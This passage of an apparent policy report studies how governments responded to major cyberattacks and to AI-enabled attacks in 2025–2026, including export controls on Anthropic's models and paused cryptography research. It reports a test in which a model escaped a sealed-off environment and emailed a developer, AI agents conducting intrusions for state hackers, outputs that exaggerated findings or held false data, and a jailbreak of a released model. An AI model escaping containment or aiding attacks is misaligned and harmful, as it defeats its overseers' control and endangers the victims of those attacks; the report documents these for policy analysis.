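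Nineteen days after the attack, TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Operators of critical pipelines had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator reachable at any hour, and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. A second directive in July required specific defenses against ransomware, a recovery plan, and an annual outside review. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), TSA used an emergency power that let it skip public comment. Directives issued this way lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments approves them, and the board approved both.

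Of the eleven attacks, the one that preceded TSA's new rules has the strongest evidence of triggering a government response. TSA already had the legal power to issue such rules but had declined to use it for 14 years, even after an official warning. It changed its position within three weeks of the attack, and the rules addressed the weakness that the attack had exposed.

The pipeline rules have also lasted longer than the software attestations. According to a later Federal Register notice, TSA rewrote them in 2022 to specify results and let operators choose the methods. In early 2026 the agency was seeking to renew its reporting requirements for another three years. It estimated that about 100 operators would spend some 80,000 hours a year on them, or roughly 800 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. A rule for 100 companies in one industry may be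 easier to defend than one for every company that sells software to the government. The shortage had also affected millions of drivers, while few people outside Washington noticed SolarWinds.

### Costa Rica's national emergency

Conti, a ransomware gang based in Russia, began attacking Costa Rican government agencies in mid-April 2022. It hit the finance ministry hardest, disabling the systems people used to pay taxes and clear goods through customs. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, refused to pay a reported $10 million ransom and said the gang wanted to destabilize the country during a change of government. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared an emergency on May 8 at the first cabinet meeting after the inauguration, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency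 amid Conti cyberattacks* reported that the declaration was thought to be the first by any government over a cyberattack.

INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022) reported that the gang had by then stolen about 672 gigabytes of data and published almost 97% of it. A trade association estimated losses of $125 million, according to sources collected in *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. The government also had to arrange advance pay for 3,160 teachers.

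Costa Rica comes closest of the eleven to a full securitization. President Chaves said the country was at war with Conti, and his emergency decree called the attack "cyber-terrorism". The decree was also an exceptional measure, because Costa Rican presidents normally declare emergencies after natural disasters, and it let agencies spend and hire faster. But its scope was narrow. Its title, listed in the Procuraduría General de la República's *Resumen Gacetario N° 3932* (2022), declares the emergency "en todo el sector público" (throughout the public sector). The decree loosened rules on the state's own agencies, and private companies kept control of their systems.

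The attacks continued despite the emergency. At the end of May another gang, Hive, hit the public health service, which had to switch off its digital patient records. Costa Rican slides hosted by the Council of Europe list delayed surgeries, appointments and laboratory results among the effects. The United States responded to what Chaves had called a war with law enforcement measures. It offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders and $5 million for information leading to the arrest of others who took part (Reed, 2022).

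### What governments did and did not do

Governments most regularly respond to major cyberattacks by creating new organizations. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to similar incidents. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) found that university experts removed the worm at most sites within two days and that it caused no permanent damage, though a few changes to the program could have made it much worse. Estonia and six NATO allies set up a research center in Tallinn in 2008, a year after the cyberattacks on Estonia.

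The 2008 breach of American military networks, which began with an infected flash drive, led to US Cyber Command, the largest organization created in response to a major cyberattack. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation in June 2009, and it began work in 2010. Deputy Secretary William Lynn later described the breach as a turning point in American cyber defense, although the military had been assembling smaller cyber units for years. Of the government responses to cyberattacks, Cyber Command is the most similar to a state AGI program. The government built its own capacity for attack and defense and left the technology industry in private hands.

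Governments have responded to cyberattacks by foreign states mainly with sanctions, indictments and public blame. To address weak security at home, they have imposed reporting duties and minimum standards. On the scale of state control, these measures went somewhat beyond mandatory reporting, since TSA told pipeline operators which defenses to install. None of them directed a company's main business or put it under state ownership.

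Officials came closest to a takeover when they removed malicious code from private computers themselves. In April 2021 the Justice Department obtained a warrant to do this on American servers after the Microsoft Exchange breach, and the FBI did much the same with hundreds of home and office routers that Volt Typhoon had hijacked. A court approved both intrusions in advance, agents deleted specific files, and the owners kept their machines.

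Governments restricted products even less often, and the restrictions were usually temporary and applied to the government's own equipment. The Pentagon banned removable drives and later partly lifted the ban. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion software, but the company stayed in business. Governments have been more willing to restrict products from rival countries. In 2024, for example, the United States banned sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky.

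Governments sometimes loosened control as well. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that telecom companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. The withdrawal happened under Trump, as did the end of the review board and of the software attestations, so a change of party may explain it better than fading fear of attack.

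### Why companies kept control

The most obvious explanation is that none of the eleven attacks is known to have killed anyone. The history of airport security in the United States supports this explanation. Airlines used to hire private contractors to screen passengers. The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and about ten weeks later Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration.

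But deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for a government takeover. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators grounded the plane without taking over its manufacturer. In September 2008, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and most of the insurer AIG because their collapse would have spread through the economy. In both airport screening and the financial rescues, officials no longer trusted the private owners to keep an essential service going. The companies in the table, by contrast, recovered, Colonial within a week. This suggests that a government would be more likely to take over an AI lab after an attack that showed the lab could not protect its models.

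Governments also need the cooperation of the private companies that own the networks, because those companies have the data, the access and most of the skilled staff. About ten private partners formally took part in the response to the Exchange breach, and GAO found that working with companies made the response more efficient. The 2008 breach fits this explanation, since the military owned the affected networks and could reorganize them. Private ownership has not always kept governments from taking control, however. In 1918, during the First World War, President Wilson used authority from Congress to put US telephone and telegraph companies under the Post Office for a year.

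Slow attribution only partly explains why governments did not respond more forcefully. It delayed penalties after WannaCry and NotPetya, because a government can hardly sanction a country it has not yet blamed. But governments could order better defenses before they named a culprit, as CISA did when it told agencies to disconnect Orion more than three weeks before officials pointed to Russia. Doubt about the culprit also does not explain why the government did not go further in regulating companies after the Colonial attack, since the FBI named the group responsible in three days.

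Governments may have restricted so little because they want to keep their own offensive tools. WannaCry spread using a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed and then lost to a group that published it. After the attack, members of Congress proposed a law on when agencies must tell companies about the flaws they find, but it did not pass. The White House published its own rules in November 2017, which still let agencies keep some flaws secret for spying. The US government has been stricter with private sellers of hacking tools, and in 2021 it put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on an export blacklist. This explanation does not extend to takeovers, though, because a government that wants offensive tools might also want control of the companies that can build them.

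Restriction would also have been hard to carry out. Malicious code is easy to copy, and hackers exploit products that millions of people depend on. Training frontier AI, by contrast, takes scarce chips, and only a few companies can do it. Frontier AI would therefore be easier to restrict after an attack, at least until someone stole or published the weights of a dangerous model.

### Limits of the comparison

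The eleven attacks in the table are all famous, some of them because of how governments reacted. Thousands of others led to no new rule, so the table probably makes governments look more responsive than they are. It also omits attacks that did physical harm, such as Stuxnet, the program that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and the 2015 attack that cut power to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Most of the responses listed are American, and none are secret retaliation. China, where the state has more power over companies, might react quite differently to an attack on the same scale.

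The delays depend on where the count starts. The response to SolarWinds took almost two years when counted from the first intrusion. The delays also cover responses of very different weight, since the fine for an Estonian student and a national emergency both count as binding acts.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that no cyberattack has caused mass casualties, though attacks have begun to contribute to some deaths. In 2024 a ransomware attack disrupted blood testing in London, and a hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Ministers proposed tighter rules for suppliers and left the testing company in private hands. Because the number of deaths has varied so little, these cases cannot show how many deaths would lead a government to take over a company, or whether any number would be enough.

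## How have governments responded to AI-enabled attacks so far?

Since late 2025, governments have faced several large AI-enabled attacks, in which AI does work that people would otherwise have to do. They have responded mostly with warnings, security advice and plans to use more AI in defense. None of the responses described here gave a government new power over an AI lab.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

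In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, but it could see only what happened on its own service, so the estimate may leave out work that people did elsewhere. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, perhaps four to six times per intrusion. They also had to check Claude's results, which often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes contained false data.

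Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. The most visible response from Washington was a hearing on December 17, where representatives of Anthropic and Google testified. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", a more cautious description than Anthropic's. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, argued that the country could not counter such attacks "with human response times alone", according to an Axios story excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack*.

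The US government was cutting its own cyber defenses at the time. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), the cybersecurity agency CISA had lost more than a third of its staff that year, and Congress had let a program lapse that protected companies from liability for sharing threat information.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Taiwanese government networks in July. In about four days, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also looked for weaknesses at government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

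Early coverage presented the attack as fully autonomous. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted by SC Media, called it "near-autonomous" because people had selected the targets, set the goals and assembled the system before the agents took over. The disagreement is largely about whether an attack that people prepared in this way should be called autonomous. Matt Hartman of the security firm Merlin Group thought the attack's low cost mattered more than its autonomy, since the attackers had used publicly available software.

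The ministry began issuing advisories on July 20 and later said the affected agencies had repaired the damage. It also introduced guidance on AI threats and a system for agencies to share intelligence. The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not name a country, although Dream had found internal notes in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland. A Taipei Times editorial called for stronger laws and closer cooperation with other countries on AI security to improve Taiwan's defenses, but did not suggest slowing AI development.

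### Power, water and the autumn wave

Other attacks that summer had physical effects, though the role of AI in them is less certain. Iranian hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days in July. Attackers also hit more than 100 American water facilities that month, 30 of them in Minnesota. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* explains that AI could make small water systems more attractive targets because it can work on many at once, while each one is hardly worth a skilled hacker's time. Probably in response, the Trump administration started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot program to find and fix security flaws at facilities in Texas.

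The autumn attacks spread more widely. Many involved Artex, a Chinese-developed program for testing computer defenses, which hackers adopted within weeks of its release. It can use AI models from many companies and directs them through most of an intrusion. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, by Greig (2026), reports that attacks on financial institutions caused national scandals in Japan and South Korea. In the United States, Microsoft linked Artex to Chinese state-backed hackers who had attacked ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers.

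South Korea's experience is the best documented. Breaches at several banks came to light on September 30, and within a week President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had taken part (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By mid-October, the attacks had hit 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks also fell by about 3%, or more than 20 trillion won, in 11 days. Customers may have moved their money in response to the breaches, but such deposits also rise and fall for other reasons.

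After finding security flaws at 130 of 555 financial firms, Korean regulators responded to cyberattacks on banks with plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable. They also considered easing rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could use AI-based defenses (Lee 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The accountability rules would increase the state's control over the financial firms under attack, but not over AI developers.

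### The official response from July to December

The table covers the main American and British responses in the second half of 2026. Acceleration here includes efforts to expand the use of AI in defense, because these efforts increase demand for AI development and make it more urgent, even when they do not fund it directly.

| Date | Response | Acceleration or restriction | State control over labs |
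|---|---|---|---|
| July | US Gold Eagle program | Mild acceleration | No new powers |
| November 13 | FBI alert on Artex | Neither | None |
| November 17 | Cantwell–Rounds letter | Acceleration, if adopted | Possibly some, through standards for AI agents |
| November 24 | British agency's assessment | Neither | None |
| November 25 | White House release on critical infrastructure | Mostly neither | None |
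| December 5 | FBI warning on automated attacks | Mild acceleration | None |

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse through which companies and federal agencies use frontier AI to find software flaws, decide which are most urgent, and get them fixed. The White House (2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that the administration was bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain", but the program relied on the government's existing powers and resources. Trump ordered its creation on June 2, so neither the Taiwan intrusion nor the autumn wave could have triggered it.

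In its September strategy, the FBI also promised to "rapidly adopt agentic AI" for defense, according to *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026). The November alert warned that Artex let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours.

Four days after the FBI's Artex alert, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, called for a national defensive effort in a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House task force on AI. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that they wanted tools that would continuously look for flaws, test repairs and block attacks before they spread. They wanted CISA to speed adoption of these tools by banks, hospitals, utilities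 and government agencies. They also proposed security standards for AI agents and a "grand challenge" to shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting people from it. Their letter has no legal force, and they did not ask for a pause in AI development or a public takeover of any lab.

The White House published its own plan on November 25 in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which presented the work as a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. The push also included new hires, according to Arcand's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). The plan came eight days after the senators' letter, but a program involving many agencies usually takes longer than that to prepare.

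Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was less inclined to treat AI as the main remedy. In a November 24 assessment, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. A week later, the agency reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It still advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and fixing flaws faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

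On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from Artex to "largely automated cyberattacks", saying that campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. It recommended automating basic containment, such as isolating an infected system, and having staff review it afterward (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI named no victims or culprits. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" such incidents (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Without a count or an estimate of the damage, outsiders can hardly judge whether the government's response is proportionate.

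### Why officials mostly ask for more defensive AI

The usual argument for using AI in defense is speed. If an attacker can gain control of a network in three hours, a security team that meets the next morning is too late. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign, it made the related argument that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also make it crucial for defense, and said its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyze the attack. Anthropic and many of the security companies that comment on such attacks sell these abilities, so they have a commercial reason to recommend them. The FBI and the two senators, who have no product to sell, reached similar conclusions.

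Restriction also looks unpromising because attackers can choose among so many models. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common in the Artex systems it examined. In the Korean attacks, the security company CrowdStrike found two Chinese models, the American model Grok, and Claude Code. Limits on one American lab would have left the attackers with alternatives. Removing the attack software didn't work either. Artex's developer took down the original in October, but researchers later counted 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of them first seen after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate security testers, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

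The case for defensive AI is weaker when repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. Cantwell and Rounds acknowledged that organizations can take weeks or months to test and install a fix, so a model that finds more flaws may only lengthen their list of repairs. In November, outages hit major American banks, airlines and technology companies, and Clayton attributed them to the rush to install fixes for flaws that defenders had found with AI. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, has warned that autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. The senators' proposal would do more good if it paid for testing and installing repairs as well as for better models.

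### What could change the response

None of the attacks described here is known to have killed anyone. Deaths would make it harder for officials to treat these attacks as a maintenance problem, but a fatal attack on a hospital might lead first to stricter rules for hospitals, since governments now put most of the burden on the organizations attacked. Officials would have more reason to restrict a model if investigators showed that the attackers could not have succeeded without it.

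A long outage would put a different kind of pressure on governments, because people would expect officials to restore the service before anyone had settled who was to blame. The British plant's four-day shutdown was apparently too limited to have this effect, and four months later the NCSC was still recommending standard precautions. Governments would find it much harder to respond with advice if a whole region lost power.

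Tracing an attack to a single lab's model would give officials a company to question, but the 2025 campaign suggests that this is not enough to prompt a stronger response. Investigators knew that the hackers had used Claude, and Washington responded with a hearing. Anthropic had discovered and reported the campaign itself, and most of the intrusions had failed. A lab that missed the warning signs before a destructive attack would be in a much weaker position. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, although that was an AI accident rather than a deliberate attack.

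### An illustration: a week without power

In this invented example, hackers using AI agents cut power to six million people in several midwestern states for a week in February. About 60 people die, mostly from cold or failed medical equipment. The decisions of the first month might go as follows.

On days 1 and 2, nobody yet knows whether the failure is an attack. Utilities try to restart the grid, governors open shelters, and the president declares a disaster. Once investigators find signs of an attack, the president can also declare a grid security emergency. The Federal Power Act then lets the energy secretary give utilities emergency orders for up to 15 days at a time. This greatly increases state control over electricity, but not over AI.

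In days 3 to 7, officials fear that the attackers are inside other power networks, so they ask the leading labs to search their records for the attackers' accounts and to lend models, engineers and compute for checking other utilities. The labs probably agree, because refusing during a blackout would be hard to defend. If one hesitates, officials could try to claim priority under the Defense Production Act, provided its powers are in force. The government is now directing some of the labs' work, though only for the emergency.

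In days 8 to 14, power is back and investigators identify the model behind the attack. If it is a Chinese model that anyone can download, the US government has no company it can order to withdraw it. Officials are more likely to seek sanctions and to fund American defensive AI, which would accelerate AI development. If the model belongs to an American lab, officials will face demands to suspend it. But utilities are using the same model to find the attackers, so a complete shutdown could leave the grid less safe. A likely compromise is to cut off most customers but keep access for the government and approved defenders, which would give officials a say over who may use the model.

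Between days 15 and 30, regulators issue new security orders for utilities, much as they did for pipelines after the Colonial attack. Congress holds hearings and quickly approves money for defensive AI. Members also revive bills they had already drafted, such as the proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems. The harder decision is when to end the government's emergency role at the labs. Officials might let it expire if the lab had detected the attackers early and helped stop them. If the attackers had stolen the model's weights, they could use it again even if their customer accounts were suspended, so officials would have a strong reason to put permanent inspectors inside the lab. None of these decisions would require the government to build AGI itself, and a president who proposed a state program that month would need a reason beyond restoring and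 protecting the grid.

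## What did Washington do when an American model became the security concern?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer, although no one was known to have caused serious harm with them. Washington had done nothing comparable after hackers used an Anthropic model in the espionage campaign of 2025. Because officials in 2026 were reacting to what a model could do, their decisions are a useful test of how a government behaves when it sees a dangerous capability before any disaster.

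### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government first clashed with Anthropic that year over contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". When Anthropic refused in February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, as Kahn recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in government work.

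Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon applied the label in February or early March. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) traces the label to two statutes on supply chain security and says Anthropic sued on March 9. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

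Grogan sees the episode as the government reclaiming its role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic by dropping it as a supplier rather than taking control of it, and the company could still sell to customers outside government work. The government also didn't give up the technology entirely. The Cairo Review notes reports from early June suggesting that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

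### Mythos and the June 2 order

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and said it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test described by Forrest (2026) in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, Anthropic asked the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computing environment. The model escaped and then emailed one of its developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called financial executives to an urgent meeting, and federal agencies rushed to get access. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, also to a selected group.

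Officials then began to discuss approving AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing them much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also considered making labs share their models with the government before general release. Technology companies and others in the White House objected to both ideas, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft order relied on voluntary sharing instead.

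Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 at a ceremony with technology executives, but the White House called off the signing at the last minute. Trump had worried that the order would stifle innovation. Media reports attributed the delay in large part to David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI czar in March. The leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days, and Sacks dropped his opposition after that change.

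The rest of the draft changed little. Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". After giving the government early access, developers would release these models first to "trusted partners" they choose with the government, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

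Cutting the period by two thirds affects only labs that agree to take part. Testers must then find the dangerous abilities, agree with the developer on how serious they are, and allow time for repairs, which the Brennan Center considers a lot to resolve in 30 days. CSIS expected little practical change, since the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. But Levi and colleagues point out that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. The order also gave the central technical judgment to an intelligence agency, a choice that became important in the autumn.

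On June 5 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Forrest quotes its policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" and its aim of keeping "technical overmatch" against rivals. The memorandum also said the federal government should not hinder innovation. The June 2 order had mostly dealt with defending the country against powerful models, and the memorandum added a push for the military and intelligence agencies to use such models themselves. It was clearly a policy of acceleration, and it came closer than any other measure that year to the purpose of a state AGI program, though its subject was military and intelligence work rather than AGI.

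### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, routed questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to invited organizations.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology with possible intelligence uses.

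The order applied to foreign residents of the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, and some companies had built the models into their own software, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. This withdrew a product that, by the company's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

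The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that the models were vulnerable, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. In The Cairo Review, Triolo suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators of the labs that depend on them.

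Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. A user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration turned up a few minor flaws that experts already knew about, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a statute with fair, transparent rules and technical evidence.

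The details remain classified or disputed, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness was. But if Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same work, restricting only its own models would have made the country only slightly safer.

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, but the administration's allies denied this. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He also pointed out that the same administration favored exporting advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that the concern went beyond one company. At the administration's request, OpenAI first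 released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

The Commerce Department acted before the testing process in the June 2 order was ready. Triolo inferred that several agencies, probably including the NSA, had been involved. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee there had been no interagency review and none was required. Officials from other agencies could still have given informal advice.

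On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", reportedly about 100 organizations, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The term usually refers to the risk that a technology will reach the wrong users. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them proactively, and cooperate with the government, DW reported. Fable 5 began to return to customers on July 1.

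The 18 days show that an administration can take a leading model off the market in one evening, without new legislation, and restore it almost as quickly. Officials may still have considered the model dangerous when they relented, since Anthropic made commitments in return and the Commerce Department kept its power to send another letter. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, it is unknown whether a court would have upheld the order. The reversal is also weak evidence of how officials would respond to a real disaster. They found it easier to relent because nobody had died, and they might have wanted far more than promises after a deadly attack carried out with Fable 5.

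### The discoveries in cryptography

In the summer of 2026, AI labs began telling the government privately that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank accounts and state secrets. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked the labs to pause this research. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

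Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's pause began in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms, Sabin reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). It urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Trump had already ordered agencies in June to finish that move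 by 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin in *Feds* (2026). The discoveries therefore sped up an existing plan to replace old encryption, rather than the development of AI.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement to mean that neither company was close to completely breaking any modern encryption.

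The NSA is now considering stricter rules, Geo News reported. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would go further than the Fable 5 order, which limited who could use a finished model, by limiting what researchers inside a lab may study.

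OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions because it has such a strong interest in encryption. The labs were less accommodating in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, one of Reuters' sources said, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

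The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes. If it saw every finding first, it could exploit a weakness before anyone else knew of it. Soghoian (2026), a cybersecurity expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the White House rules on disclosing software flaws probably do not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Soghoian also told Reuters that the proposed restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

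### Did acceleration win, or did state control grow?

CSIS and The Cairo Review draw different lessons from the events of 2026. CSIS concluded in June that the administration's "accelerationists" still prevailed. It noted that the licensing idea had disappeared, the review period had shrunk after executives objected, and the order's first line attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden it with regulation. CSIS wrote this before the export order, but some later events fit its view, including the quick return of Fable 5 and the September accord in which AI companies agreed to regulate themselves.

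Other events fit Triolo's claim in The Cairo Review that state control grows through improvised responses, especially the requests about GPT-5.6 and cryptography. VandeHei goes further, describing something like "a secret regulatory regime" in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but does not name them. If this account is correct, the voluntary reviews have in practice become a requirement for approval before release for at least some models.

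The table sorts the main measures by their effect on the speed of AI development and on state control.

| Measure | Effect on speed | Effect on state control over labs | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain label, February–March | Restricted government use | Pressure on Anthropic's terms of use | Binding; a judge found it unconstitutional |
| Order of June 2 | Possible delay of up to 30 days; more AI in cyber defense | Early access to models | Voluntary for labs |
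| Memorandum of June 5 | Acceleration | None stated | Policy for federal agencies |
| Export order, June 12–30 | Restriction | License needed for foreign users | Binding, then withdrawn |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | Restriction | Government approved the first users | Request |
| Cryptography pauses, autumn | Restriction of one field | Influence over research inside labs | Request |

CSIS was mostly right about speed, and Triolo about control. The administration's general policies favored rapid development, while its restrictions targeted particular models or a single field of research. Most of these restrictions were brief or were requests that a lab could in theory refuse. But every lab had seen how quickly the Commerce Department could take a product off the market, which probably made later requests harder to refuse.

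Triolo also expected the confusion over Fable 5 to lead to clearer authorities and mandatory reporting. That had not happened by early December, when the NSA was still relying on private requests and proposals. Informal control lets officials avoid persuading Congress or admitting that they have adopted something close to licensing, but customers cannot predict when a model might become unavailable. Triolo warns that this uncertainty makes open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones that Washington cannot switch off.

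## Would a serious AI accident bring restriction or state control?

Unlike an attack, an AI accident has no perpetrators for a government to blame, so officials must decide whether the technology failed, whether a company was careless, and whether the harm needs a response at all. Officials who blame the technology are more likely to restrict it, while those who blame the company are more likely to seek state control. If the harm is small or people dispute its cause, little may change.

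### The case for each outcome
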